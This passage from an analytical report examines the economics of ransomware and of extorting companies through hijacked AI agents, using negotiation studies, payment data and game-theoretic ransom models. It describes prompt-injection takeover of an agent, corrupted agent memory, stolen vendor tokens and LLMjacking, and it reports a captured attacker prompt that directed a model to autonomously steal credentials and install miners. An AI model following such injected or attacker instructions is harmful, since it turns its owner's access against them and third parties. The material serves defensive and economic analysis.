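The payment amounts apply less well to Larkfield than the payment rates do. Larkfield's revenue is presumably well under $50 million, so Sophos' median payment of $50,000 for companies of that size is a better guide than Coveware's $400,000 or GuidePoint's $600,000 for ShinyHunters. But the $50,000 comes from companies whose data was encrypted, and most of them wanted their files back. The figure would probably be lower for stolen furniture orders.

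No published payment rate covers threats to keep misusing an agent or to leave its memory corrupted. Even if Coveware received such cases, its reports might not show them separately. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) puts break-ins through OAuth permissions and connected applications in the same category as break-ins through ordinary remote-access software.

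## What negotiations show and what payment buys

Ransom talks usually take place in a private chat run by the criminals. Some of these chats have become public because a gang published them to embarrass a victim or because somebody broke into the gang's systems. They show how attackers choose a price and how far they will lower it, while police files and later leaks show what victims got for their money. Decryption keys mostly worked. Promises to delete data have been much less reliable, and an attacker who copies data through an agent can often offer little beyond such a promise.

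### How attackers choose a price

Early ransomware attackers demanded the same sum from every victim. Pepijn Hack, an analyst at the security company Fox-IT, collected more than 700 negotiations from 2019 and 2020 to study attackers' pricing. *Ransomware negotiation the economic basis of adversaries*, published by Fox-IT's parent company, NCC Group, describes two newer methods. Some attackers charge less per computer when a victim pays to unlock more of them, and others set the price by the victim's size or yearly revenue.

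The threat intelligence company Intel 471 puts the usual demand at roughly 1% to 5% of revenue. According to its *Ransomware negotiations what CISOs should know before negotiating*, small companies sometimes face a higher percentage because attackers expect them to be less able to cope with an interruption. If Larkfield took in $10 million a year, it could expect an opening demand of $100,000 to $500,000.

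Attackers get figures on a victim's finances from public sources and from the victim's own files. The Conti gang, whose internal chats leaked in 2022, adjusted its demands to public information about a victim's finances, according to an analysis by the security company Team Cymru cited in *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025). LockBit's affiliates, the criminals who rent its ransomware and share the proceeds with its operators, searched stolen documents. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes chats from the database behind LockBit's management system, which was leaked in May 2025. In some, affiliates told victims that their insurance contract would cover the ransom, and in another, the affiliate cited the balance on the victim's bank statements.

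Insurance may help an attacker keep the ransom high. In the Dutch cases that Houba and colleagues studied, insured victims received smaller discounts. The researchers suggest that insurance can also make it easier to refuse to pay, because many policies cover the revenue a company loses while its systems are down.

A hijacked agent could make this research easier. An AI office assistant with access to managers' email might see the company's insurance policy, though Larkfield's customer-service agent would not. The attacker could also keep reading while managers discussed how much to offer. A company that suspects a hijack should therefore hold that discussion somewhere its agents cannot read.

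### Discounts, deadlines and the length of talks

Houba and colleagues analysed 237 chats from 23 gangs, taken from the website Ransomware.live in July 2025. Discounts were more common and larger in longer chats.

| Messages in the chat | Chats | Share with a discount | Median discount | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | none | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 23% | 23% | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46% | 42% | 20% |
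| 51–100 | 63 | 73% | 58% | 44% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 86% | 66% | 45% |

Writing more may not in itself bring the price down, because victims who intend to pay have a reason to keep talking, and those who refuse tend to stop early. In the Dutch cases, where the researchers measured length in days, longer negotiations were more likely to produce a discount but less likely to end in payment. The results for messages and days are compatible, because a chat can last for weeks with few messages while a company stalls or waits for approval.

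Attackers also build discounts into their opening price. The Dutch victims seldom paid when the attacker demanded a low, fixed sum, and paid more often when the attacker started high and came down. The discount probably did not persuade them, because attackers bargain with victims who have more to lose, and the size of the discount had no clear effect on payment once the researchers controlled for the number of messages.

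Gangs differ in how much they will lower their demands. The 32 Conti chats had a median opening demand of $1.04 million and a median negotiated price of $325,000, and ten victims paid. LockBit's 45 chats had a median opening demand of $1.4 million and a median negotiated price of $1 million, and only three victims paid. Houba and colleagues think LockBit's reluctance to lower its price was probably a poor strategy.

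Published average discounts depend on which chats they include. Houba and colleagues put Conti's average discount at 41%, while Ransomware.live's *Negotiation Analytics* gives 60% for the same number of chats. The website probably averages only the chats in which the price fell. That happened in about two-thirds of Conti's chats, so counting the rest as zero discounts would lower the 60% average to about 40%.

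Ransomware.live's collection has since grown to 278 chats, of which 77, or 28%, ended in a confirmed payment. Those victims paid $19.8 million in total, an average of about $257,000. eSecurity Planet's *Ransomware Negotiations Mirror Aggressive Sales Tactics* summarizes a Nord Security study of 246 chats from 2020 to 2026. About 26% of those victims paid, with a median discount of 57%. The two collections probably share many chats, so the second only weakly confirms the first. Neither is a random sample. In Ransomware.live's collection, ten of the Nightspire gang's 11 victims paid and none of DragonForce's 23 did, probably more because of how the chats became public than because of either gang's skill.

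LockBit's database is a better record of one gang's work because its chats were not selected. It holds 208 chats from December 2024 to April 2025, of which Castaño and colleagues analysed 51. In many of the 208, the victim never wrote anything. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, read 12 LockBit chats. The two sides discussed price in eight of them, discounts ranged from 5% to 70%, and talks lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Techzine's *Leaked LockBit chats reveal how professional ransomware group operates* describes a demand that fell from $120,000 to $40,000. Some affiliates took about 20% off for payment in Monero, a cryptocurrency harder to trace than Bitcoin.

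LockBit's victims do not seem to have paid much in total. In the chats, Castaño and colleagues found 19 Bitcoin addresses that had received a total of 6.8 bitcoin, worth less than $800,000 throughout the period.

Deadlines are mostly a pressure tactic. Victims are often told that the price will double after 48 hours, but Houba and colleagues write that experienced negotiators know attackers rarely enforce this. Icarus's 48-hour deadline for Huntress fits the pattern, since Icarus published the company's files six days later. ENCFORGE's operator threatens in the ransom note to delete the decryption key after seven days. That threat is harder to dismiss because the operator has no known record of keeping or ignoring deadlines.

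The Silent Ransom group, which stole law firms' files, pushed for higher payments. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes thousands of the group's messages from August 2025 to September 2026, which an unknown person published in early October. The "agents" were people the gang hired to enter offices and copy files. Members tracked about 50 organizations through stages they called "chat", "offer", "contract" and "gold". In one negotiation, they mocked an opening offer of $100,000, apparently from the victim, as "missing a zero". Later entries rose in steps to a $6 million contract, followed by "gold".

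Martin puts the settlements that the gang recorded at roughly $200 million. Paganini (2026), in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, puts the number of law firms at 27 over six months, which averages about $7.7 million each. These are the gang's own numbers, and although Chainalysis matched some of the gang's cryptocurrency addresses to its known extortions, it could not confirm the total. The very large payments that raised Coveware's average in the second quarter of 2026 make sums of this size plausible, at least for firms whose clients would leave if their files became public.

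### Decryption keys

Attackers who lock a company's files commonly unlock a few samples for free before it pays, and LockBit accepted up to 10 megabytes of samples in its chat. According to Information Age, some victims seemed more trusting after this test, including one who wrote, "Well, we trust you. Payment will be made today." The test shows that the attacker has a working key, but not that the attacker will hand it over or that it will unlock everything.

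Houba and colleagues found that, of the 119 victims in the Dutch cases who paid, three never received a key, eight received one that came late or worked only in part, and nine faced a further demand after the first payment. Nearly all payers eventually got a key, but about one in six had some trouble, assuming no victim had more than one of these problems.

When attackers demanded more money, it was usually for the rest of the victim's systems. One company paid €10,000, and the attacker then said this covered only one server and asked for about €1.3 million. The company had no backups but still refused, and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery. Another paid €6,000, then €4,500 more, and got all its files back. Most victims who faced further demands had no usable backups, so they had little to bargain with.

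LockBit's chats also include complaints about keys that failed. Affiliates blamed other software for interrupting the encryption, or blamed the victims for stopping it. In two cases involving Russian-speaking victims, whom the gang officially avoids, the administrator provided free decryption tools that the victims said did not work.

### Promises to delete data

A victim of data theft who pays may receive only a chat message saying the files are gone. Veeam points out that even real evidence of deletion covers one copy, and others may exist. *Understanding Transactional Uncertainty In Ransomware* (Hoevel, 2026), a study of 107 negotiation chats, lists repeated extortion among victims' worries. Attackers are also unsure, for example, about how much the data is worth to the victim.

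In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other police forces seized LockBit's systems and found that the gang still held data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. According to Coveware, many lawyers and incident specialists had recommended paying LockBit because it had a strong financial reason to keep its word and victims' data seldom appeared in public after payment.

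The discovery does not prove that LockBit sold or published those files. Victims who paid may have got the silence they wanted, at least until the police arrived. But they had paid for deletion, which would also have protected them if someone later stole the files from LockBit, police arrested its members, or the group changed its mind.

Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system, faced a second ransom demand after its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid the first. In February 2024 an affiliate of the gang ALPHV, or BlackCat, locked Change's systems and copied patients' records. UnitedHealth paid $22 million in Bitcoin, as its chief executive, Andrew Witty, later confirmed to Congress. Within weeks of the attack, ALPHV's operators shut the gang down. Somebody claiming to be the affiliate complained that the operators had kept the whole sum and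 said he still had the data. In April another gang, RansomHub, published samples of the data and demanded payment. It is not publicly known whether UnitedHealth paid again. The theft affected about 190 million people.

UnitedHealth had paid the ransomware's operators, but the affiliate had the files. LockBit's chats show the same separation. One victim, whom RansomHub had attacked, was puzzled to find himself talking to LockBit. The affiliate explained that he had changed gangs and brought the victim's data with him. Castaño and colleagues traced the payments and found that about a fifth of each ransom usually went to LockBit and the rest probably to the affiliate. LockBit's promises therefore depended on affiliates who could leave at any time.

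The Silent Ransom leak exposed victims in a different way because, according to Coveware, the chats identified several organizations that had paid to keep their incidents secret. The gang may have kept its side of the bargain, since the leak came from somebody else and Martin describes an archive of messages, not of stolen client files. In one chat, a law firm's representative offered $1 million but, citing what the police had found at LockBit, asked for proof that every digital and physical copy would be destroyed, which the gang had no way to provide.

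Other gangs have also lost control of their data, so even a criminal who means to keep a promise of silence may be unable to. The group behind the Klue theft lost some of its data to rivals, and in May 2026 the administrator of a gang called The Gentlemen admitted that an internal database had leaked. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) uses the leaked discussions to describe how the gang works.

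### Do gangs have a reputation to protect?

The best argument for paying is that extortionists want to be paid again. If a gang cheats, negotiating firms hear about it and advise their next clients to refuse. Houba and colleagues find support for this in the Dutch cases. Some victims faced further demands, but none over stolen data that the attacker had failed to delete, and nobody who paid after a first attack suffered another within a year. One manufacturer received only one of three keys, and got the other two without paying more by pointing out that withholding them would damage the attacker's reputation.

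This is good evidence about keys, because a victim notices at once if a key fails and can tell others. It is much weaker evidence about whether criminals delete stolen data. The Dutch attacks all took place before 2023, at least a year before police found the files that LockBit had kept, and victims have nothing to report while their data merely sits on a criminal's server. The sample is also small. If 40 of the 119 payers had paid over stolen data and none had faced a second demand, the true rate of second demands could still be as high as 7%.

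LockBit had more reason than almost any other gang to protect its reputation. Castaño and colleagues note that its ransomware was the most widely deployed in the world in 2022. It kept victims' data anyway, probably because doing so would not hurt its reputation as long as victims could not find out.

Few extortionists in 2026 have as much to lose. In the third quarter, no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases. The five largest groups, together with attackers who work alone or in very small teams, made up about 29%, and smaller groups made up the remaining 70% or so. Three of the five largest groups were new to the list. Veeam explains that negotiators can predict what established groups will do from their past prices, their leaks and whether their keys worked. A new group has no such record, and it can borrow a famous name or drop its own after one bad deal. Krebs on Security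 reports that the group using the ShinyHunters name threatens its victims in Telegram channels that soon disappear.

An attacker's reputation can follow them from one gang to another. In one LockBit chat, an affiliate who had moved from another group told the victim's negotiator his old identity on a criminal forum. Lone attackers' share of Coveware's cases also fell from 17% in the second quarter to 6% in the third, although that could change quickly because Coveware has only about 100 cases a quarter. Reputation probably still protects some victims who pay for decryption keys. Coveware expects some groups to go back to disrupting systems because victims have become less willing to pay for promises about stolen data.

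Veeam suggests that a victim ask how much payment would change the chance, timing or severity of future harm. Payment may delay publication or make it less likely, which can help a company that needs a few months to warn its customers. The value of paying depends on how likely it is to have these effects, which nobody has measured.

### AI in the negotiations

In November 2026, Israel's Channel 12 reported that Russian hackers had used an AI agent to set and negotiate a ransom. According to Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026), the hackers stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company, including financial reports and executives' personal information. The agent examined the files, estimated that the company could afford about $500,000 and helped draft a demand for that amount.

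A company representative replied that his manager would not approve anything near the hackers' demand, that experts put the usual cost at $60,000 to $80,000, and that he was willing to negotiate. The hackers gave the reply to the agent, which concluded that the company was open to negotiation and advised them to present the payment as "insurance" against the damage from a leak. The security company Gambit Security uncovered the case. The news site NEWSru.co.il reports that nobody has named the company or said whether it paid.

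The agent does not seem to have been an especially skilled negotiator. Its analysis of the representative's reply only restated it. By Intel 471's rule of thumb, $500,000 is a normal demand for a company with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and a large company probably earns more. Nord Security's median discount would have reduced the price to $215,000, about three times what the company's experts had suggested. The agent probably helped the hackers mainly by saving time, since a person would need months to read half a million files.

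One of the researchers recommended good backups as a defence against such attacks, but the Israeli company faced the publication of its files, which backups cannot prevent.

FulcrumSec, an extortion group that appeared around September 2025, also uses AI to study what it has stolen. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes the group's demand for $25 million from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The group claimed to have taken 1.3 terabytes of data, including private AI models for drug discovery. It told the website DataBreaches that a team of AI agents had analysed those models and that the data could save competitors three to five years of work. FulcrumSec has a reason to exaggerate that estimate, but it gives Novo Nordisk a specific loss to consider when deciding whether to pay.

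FulcrumSec has also used LLMjacking to prepare an extortion. After breaking into the technology company Avnet in October 2025, it claimed to have used Avnet's stolen OpenAI key to summarize the stolen data with ChatGPT. It gave an account that publicizes breaches a finished report with a list of files, pictures and an explanation of its logo. A stolen key normally costs its owner some computing charges, but this one also helped the thief work out what to threaten.

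GuidePoint Security believes that the DragonForce gang uses language models to invent plausible ways to pressure victims. The gang has claimed to have lawyers on staff, which implies that it knows a victim's reporting duties. It is not clear that this works. Uren writes that DragonForce sometimes gets paid, but none of its 23 chats on Ransomware.live ended in payment. Uren contrasts both groups with less experienced hackers, including the operator of JADEPUFFER, who used AI to break in and then struggled to make money.

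Researchers have mostly used language models to analyze ransom negotiations, not to conduct them. Castaño and colleagues had a model label groups of LockBit messages. Cerutti, Giacomin and Loreggia (2026) found that the language of such negotiations follows recognizable routines, and note that few studies have examined real ones. If ransom negotiations are this repetitive, a model could probably learn to imitate them, but that would not show that it gets victims to pay more.

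*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies agents that receive threats. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an owner has an agent care about, in the hope that anyone who threatens the agent will target that instead of the owner's real interests. Each scenario in the paper specifies the threatener, the target, the demand and the cost of carrying out the threat. A criminal who already holds a company's files would probably have little reason to threaten the surrogate goal, so the idea may be more useful for agents that bargain with other companies' agents than for ransom talks.

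### What an attacker who holds an agent could offer

An attacker can easily prove that he has copied data by handing over a random sample, which Klue suggested its customers request. The sample would not show that he is the only one who has the data. To prove that he still controls the agent, he would have to use it, for instance by having it send a message from Larkfield's mailbox, and that would help Larkfield find the access it needs to cut off.

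Larkfield can replace a token or rebuild the agent without the attacker's help, but if he has encrypted the agent's memory or a fine-tuned model, he can offer to sell the key, and Larkfield's vendor can test it. The test should include a large file, because a small settings file may decrypt perfectly even if an interruption during encryption damaged a model of many gigabytes. A vendor that had recorded the original model's checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, could confirm that the restored model was identical.

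Larkfield could check every entry on a list of the false notes the attacker planted in the agent's memory, but it could not tell whether the list was complete. The attacker could hold some entries back and charge for them later, as some attackers in the Dutch cases did with additional servers.

If the attacker took over the agent by prompt injection, he could offer the text of the email that worked. The vendor could try it on a copy of the agent and block it the same day. However, Larkfield may already have the email in its mailbox, unless he had the agent delete it, and he may know other wordings that work. If he promised to stop flooding the mailbox, Larkfield could easily check each day that he had, but he would have learned that Larkfield pays and could start again whenever he liked.

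The extortionist could only promise to delete the customers' names, addresses and complaints. If he gave the files to his own AI agents to read, as the Israeli company's attackers did, copies may remain in the agents' memory or in a model provider's logs, and he might not be able to delete them all even if he wanted to.

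## Economic models of ransom applied to agents

Since the 1970s, economists have studied what victims will pay, first in kidnappings and later in ransomware attacks. They use game theory to work out each side's best move given what it expects the other side to do. Their models cannot establish how often victims of extortion through hijacked agents will pay, but they show which conditions must hold for a victim to pay or an attacker to profit.

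### The kidnapping game

In 1976 the economist Reinhard Selten modelled a kidnapping as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates the game in full. The kidnapper demands a sum *D*, and the family makes an offer *C*, which may be lower. He then either accepts the offer and releases the hostage or kills the hostage. Killing earns him nothing and brings a harsher punishment if the police catch him. A family that knew he was perfectly rational would therefore offer almost nothing, and he would accept it.

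Selten got around this by assuming that a low offer may provoke the kidnapper to kill irrationally. The probability is *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how dangerous he is. The risk is zero if the family pays in full. The kidnapper's best demand is then

*D* = [*a* / (1 + *a*)] × [*W* / (1 − *q*)]

where *W* is the family's loss if the hostage dies, expressed in money, and *q* is the chance that the police catch him. The family pays this demand in full. If he asked for more, the family would offer less than before, and above a certain demand it would offer nothing. Better policing raises the demand, because the family gets its money back if the police catch him, but it lowers the profit he can expect.

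Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, replace the hostage with encrypted files. *W* becomes the victim's loss without the files, and *a* becomes how likely the victim thinks it is that haggling will get the files destroyed. Suppose a company would lose $300,000 without its files and the police have no chance of catching the attacker. If *a* is 0.5, the attacker should demand $100,000. If *a* is 0.1, he should demand about $27,000. If the company has a working backup, *W* is close to zero and he has no reason to attack.

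In this formula, the demand cannot exceed half of *W* when the police are powerless, because the victim can always offer slightly less and accept a small risk. Cartwright and colleagues expect a criminal who refuses every counter-offer to get close to the full value.

The attacker's profit also depends on restoring files after payment. If decryption fails by accident in a fifth of cases, the most profitable ransom falls by a fifth. If restoring files costs him money, victims will expect him to take the ransom without restoring them, so nobody will pay and he will have no reason to attack. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that he earns most with a reputation for being harsh towards victims who refuse and reliable towards those who pay. An attacker who is paid to delete stolen data is more tempted to cheat, because the copy he keeps may be worth something.

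Selten's kidnapper knows what the hostage is worth to the family, whereas a ransomware attacker usually has to guess. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) finds that models reproduce the behaviour of real attackers only if they include such imperfect information. Cartwright and colleagues consider the case where some victims have much more to lose than others. Suppose one victim in ten would lose $3 million and the rest $30,000, and *a* is again 0.5. Every victim would pay a demand of $10,000. Nine in ten would refuse a demand of $1 million, but the attacker would still earn more from it, an average of $100,000 per victim.

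### Pledges never to pay

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with hostage takers. The usual argument for such a pledge is that attackers who expect nothing will stop attacking. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explained that the argument holds only if attackers believe the pledge, the government knows beforehand how much it will lose by refusing, attackers gain nothing unless their demands are met, and protection is good enough to make attacks fail.

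After kidnappers seize someone important enough, refusing their demands can be worse for the government than giving in. Economists call a policy of refusal time-inconsistent because the government will want to abandon it when it matters. Sandler and Arce's examples include the Reagan administration, which publicly refused to negotiate and then traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986.

A company that pledged never to pay over data stolen through its agent would face the same difficulties. It can't know what the agent will have read by the time of the theft. The attacker also gains from a refusal, because he can sell the files or publish them to frighten his next victim. And the company could break its pledge in secret.

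A government expects to face hostage takers again, so it benefits later from a reputation for refusing to pay. Cartwright and colleagues point out that ransomware hits a different company each time, so the benefit of one company's refusal goes to the others. A vendor that holds tokens for hundreds of customers is more like a government, because thieves will probably target it more than once.

### Backups and prices

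Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, built what they believed was the first game-theoretic model of ransomware. In the model, organizations decide how much to spend on backups before they know whether anyone will attack them. After an attack, an organization pays only if the ransom is no more than *L*/*b*, where *L* is the cost of permanently losing its data and *b* is its backup effort, such as how often it makes copies. A company willing to pay up to $70,000 with weekly backups would pay up to $10,000 with daily ones.

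In a simulation of 100 identical organizations with invented costs, when backups were very cheap, every organization made so many that ransoms could not cover the attacker's expenses, and he stayed away. At somewhat higher backup costs, the organizations would together have been better off making enough backups to keep him away, but each one made fewer to save money, and he attacked. In a version with two groups, the attacker concentrated on the group with more to lose, which made the other group safer.

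The model assumes that an attacker who receives payment always restores the data. It also covers only encryption, and Laszka and colleagues note that backups do not deter thieves who copy data.

Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, treat the attacker as a monopolist who sells victims their own files. In their example, he charges everyone $300, 40% of victims pay, and each payer costs him $10 to deal with, so he makes $11,600 from every 100 victims. If he raises the price to $350 and 30% pay, he makes only $10,200 and should lower the price. If 35% still pay at $350, he makes $11,900 and should keep raising it. By experimenting, he can find the most profitable price without knowing anything about individual victims. If the number of payers falls in a straight line as the price rises, fewer than half of the victims pay at that price. A falling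 payment rate can therefore mean that attackers have raised their prices to suit the victims with the most to lose.

Attackers earn even more if they can charge each victim a different price. In *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (2020), Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright asked 149 people at a British university what their files were worth to them. The researchers estimated that better pricing would roughly double the criminals' profits and raise the average loss per victim from about £150 to £250. Most respondents were students, so the sums do not carry over to companies.

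They also warn that their model suits indiscriminate attacks better than attacks on chosen organizations. A token theft from a vendor mixes the two. The thief gets whatever customers the vendor has, but he can read each customer's records before he names a price. AI agents that read stolen files, like the one used against the Israeli company, make reading those records much cheaper.

### Claims about stolen data

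In data-theft extortion, the victim still has its files and often does not know whether the attacker has them too. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models this as a signalling game, in which one side has information that the other must infer from the first side's actions. The attacker either claims to have copied data or keeps quiet, and the victim decides whether to believe him and pay. The model has five equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour. With values close to those in real Dutch cases, the model predicts that attackers are likely to claim a theft whether or not it happened.

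Proving what was stolen can help or hurt an attacker's chances of being paid. One Dutch victim had backups but paid after the attacker sent a list of stolen files that included customers' data. Another received a similar list, decided that the files did not matter and refused to pay, and the attacker published them. In *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright add that attackers also find it hard to estimate what the stolen files are worth.

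In the same Dutch records, 37.5% of victims paid when the researchers were fairly confident that the attacker had taken data, compared with 28.9% when they were fairly confident that no data had been taken. The average opening demand was €2.96 million in the first group and €0.47 million in the second. These differences may arise simply because attackers steal more often from larger companies. The other analysis of the Dutch cases, which separated the effects of different circumstances, found no clear link between theft and the decision to pay.

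False claims of data theft should be easier to make against a company that uses agents. If Larkfield's database logs a thief's queries the same way as the agent's normal work, Larkfield will have trouble showing that nothing was stolen. *Ransomware Negotiation* includes a variable for how credible the attacker's threat is, which Larkfield could lower by asking for a random sample of its records.

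### When paying and attacking make sense

These models lead to a fairly simple rule for the victim. A victim gains by paying when

*R* < (*d* × *L*) − *k*

*R* is the ransom. *L* is the loss that payment would avoid if the attacker kept his word, *d* is the chance that he does, and *k* is the added cost of paying, such as lawyers, negotiators and the risk of a second demand. Laszka's rule for backups is the special case in which the attacker always keeps his word and paying costs nothing extra.

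*L* is usually much smaller than the total damage. Suppose a theft of customer records costs Larkfield $200,000, mostly for investigating the theft, notifying customers and replacing systems. Larkfield has to spend that money whether or not it pays the ransom. Suppose also that publication would cost it another $40,000 in lost orders (*L*), the attacker has a 60% chance of keeping quiet if paid, and the added costs are $10,000. Larkfield should then pay no more than $14,000.

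Even this is too high if the attacker might not publish the data after a refusal. Police officers told Meurs and colleagues that some gangs publish only large organizations' data, to build a reputation for attacking prominent victims. If the chance of publication is one in two, *L* falls to $20,000 and the most Larkfield should pay to $2,000.

The attacker gains when

*N* × *s* × *A* > *C*

*N* is the number of victims the extortionist reaches, *s* the share who pay, *A* the average payment and *C* his costs, including his time and the risk of prison. The two conditions are connected because *s* is the share of victims for whom his price satisfies the first condition, or who wrongly believe that it does, so he can't raise *A* without losing some payers.

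### A theft that reaches 195 companies

The rival gang in the Klue case claimed 195 victims, and the median payment by Coveware's clients in the same quarter was $150,000. If every payer had paid that much, the attacker's income would have depended on the payment rate as follows.

| Share who pay | Where the rate comes from | Number of payers | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Cl0p's Accellion campaign in 2021 | about 49 | $7.3 million |
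| 2.5% | Cl0p's MOVEit campaign in 2023 | about 5 | $0.73 million |
| 0% | Cl0p's Cleo campaign in 2024 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from different sets of victims, and nobody has observed them together. Only about two dozen companies had confirmed being affected, and at a 2.5% payment rate, probably at most one would pay. The $150,000 includes payments for decryption keys, which Klue's customers did not need.

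The figure is also a median, while the income depends on the average. The average in that quarter was $1.88 million, mostly because of law firms, and five payments of that size would total more than $9 million. Most of Klue's customers had lost sales contacts, so the median is the better guess for them, but one customer with something to hide could change the total.

The Snowflake thefts of 2024 offer a rough check, because prosecutors' figures cover a whole campaign. The thieves took in more than $2.5 million from more than 165 organizations. At the same average, 195 organizations would yield about $3 million, which is what the table would give at a payment rate of 10%. The Snowflake thieves had more sensitive data, however, so $3 million is probably too high for a theft like Klue's.

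If each of the 195 companies decided independently and had a 2.5% chance of paying, the chance that none paid would be under 1%. In practice the companies hear the same news and often get the same advice, so a campaign in which nobody pays, like Cleo, is much more likely. But a single payment of $150,000 is enough for the attacker to profit if the theft cost him less.

The attacker can also demand payment from the vendor, as Icarus did. If a vendor has 300 customers who each pay it $20,000 a year, and publication would drive away an extra 5% of them, it would lose $300,000 a year. The attacker therefore has a chance at a large payment from a single negotiation, and he can still approach the customers if it fails.

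### Why one victim's payment harms the next

A payment can be the right choice for the victim and still leave companies as a whole worse off. Suppose Larkfield saves $10,000 by paying. The payment helps fund the next theft, and other criminals learn that furniture shops pay. If the resulting attacks cost other companies $50,000, the harm is five times the benefit. Larkfield bears almost none of that harm, so it has little financial reason to consider it.

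Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* studies the externality of ransom payments in a model where several firms face attacks over many periods and each decides whether to pay. A tax or subsidy can correct the firms' choices if attackers do not change their behaviour in response to policy. If they do, for example by adjusting their demands, it can even make victims more willing to pay. A ban on payments may then be the only remedy, although whether bans work in practice is an empirical question.

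There is some evidence from kidnapping that concessions encourage further extortion. Laszka and colleagues cite a study of incident data which found that giving in to terrorist kidnappers leads to substantially more kidnappings. Terrorists usually target the same few governments repeatedly, so the effect of one ransomware payment on later attacks is probably weaker and harder to measure.

If the vendor Klue did pay Icarus, it may have protected its own customers while making token theft from other vendors more attractive. Those vendors' customers had no say in the decision.

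### The four threats to a company with an agent

An attacker who threatens to publish data copied through an agent can reach many companies at once, so *N* can be large. But *d* is low because nobody can check that the data has been deleted, and *L* is small next to what the theft has already cost most companies, except law firms and similar businesses. The attacker's income should therefore come from a few victims with a lot to lose, while most others refuse.

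If the attacker locks or destroys something, the victim can test his key, and in the Dutch cases nearly all payers eventually received one. *L* depends almost entirely on whether the victim has copies. A vendor might have to spend $200,000 to rebuild a fine-tuned model, a sum within Sysdig's estimates for ENCFORGE. If the key has a 90% chance of working and paying costs an extra $10,000, the vendor might reasonably pay up to $170,000. If it had a copy from last week, it would lose only a week's work and should pay very little. *N* is usually smaller too, because the attacker needs permission to change files at each company, and vendors' tokens often allow only reading.

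When an attacker threatens to keep misusing an agent, *L* is small, because the owner can usually shut the agent down and paying prevents only the damage done before then. The threat works much better against a validator, a computer that helps confirm transactions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The network can destroy part of the owner's deposit if the validator breaks the rules. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) considers an attacker who has stolen the validator's key. He can prove cryptographically that he has it, the owner needs time to withdraw from the network, and a program on the blockchain can carry out the terms of the deal, so the owner can know that paying will prevent a larger loss. None of this holds for Larkfield's agent, whose tokens Larkfield can cancel. An agent that controlled cryptocurrency under a key its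 owner could not replace would be more vulnerable, though a thief might take the money instead.

Corrupted memory can do enormous damage and still give the victim little reason to pay. *L* is close to zero for the hospital whose agent had been writing to patients' records, because the hospital would have to check every entry even with the attacker's list of changes. The list might be worth something if it helped the hospital decide which patients to check first.

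### Other ways to make money from stolen access

Attackers will choose extortion only if it pays better than their alternatives. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, September 2026) describes attackers whose agents broke into companies, took card records and installed programs on shops' websites to capture more. If the attackers had instead demanded money from all 27 companies, and a quarter had paid $150,000 each, they would have made about $1 million. They would have made more by selling the 600,000 records at any price above about $1.70 each, or above about 17 cents each if only 2.5% of the companies would have paid.

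Klue's attacker had no such choice. Sales contacts and price quotes have few buyers, and they mattered most to the companies they came from. Extortion suits data worth much more to the victim than to a stranger, such as a law firm's files, while direct theft suits card numbers, cryptocurrency and refunds. At Larkfield, an attacker who could issue refunds would probably do that first.

Selling access is quicker than extorting victims and requires no negotiation with them. The security company Okta examined 7 gigabytes of data that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers and that somebody released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026), the data contained 1,843 unexpired login tokens and 24 working keys for AI services. Most of its tens of thousands of tokens had already expired, so sellers have to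 sell access quickly, and buyers risk that it will stop working.

Stolen model access (LLMjacking) is useful to a criminal even if he never sells it. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attacking agent sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the instructions told the model to look for more targets, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. If the service had been real, the victim would have paid for the computing, and the attacker would have avoided being banned by an AI provider.

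*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) adds that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests, most of them from people or programs looking for models to use or trying stolen keys. The requests show plenty of demand for free model access, but not how much the scheme earned, because the decoy never ran the attacker's tools.

Criminals can also combine these uses, as long as the ransom demand comes last. An attacker could first run his own work on the victim's AI account, empty any wallets and copy the data. The attacker in Unit 42's case ran parts of his attack on the victim's AI service before negotiating, and FulcrumSec claimed to have used Avnet's own key to prepare its extortion. When the ransom adds to other income, extortion can be worth trying even if very few victims pay.

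### How cheaper attacks change the sum

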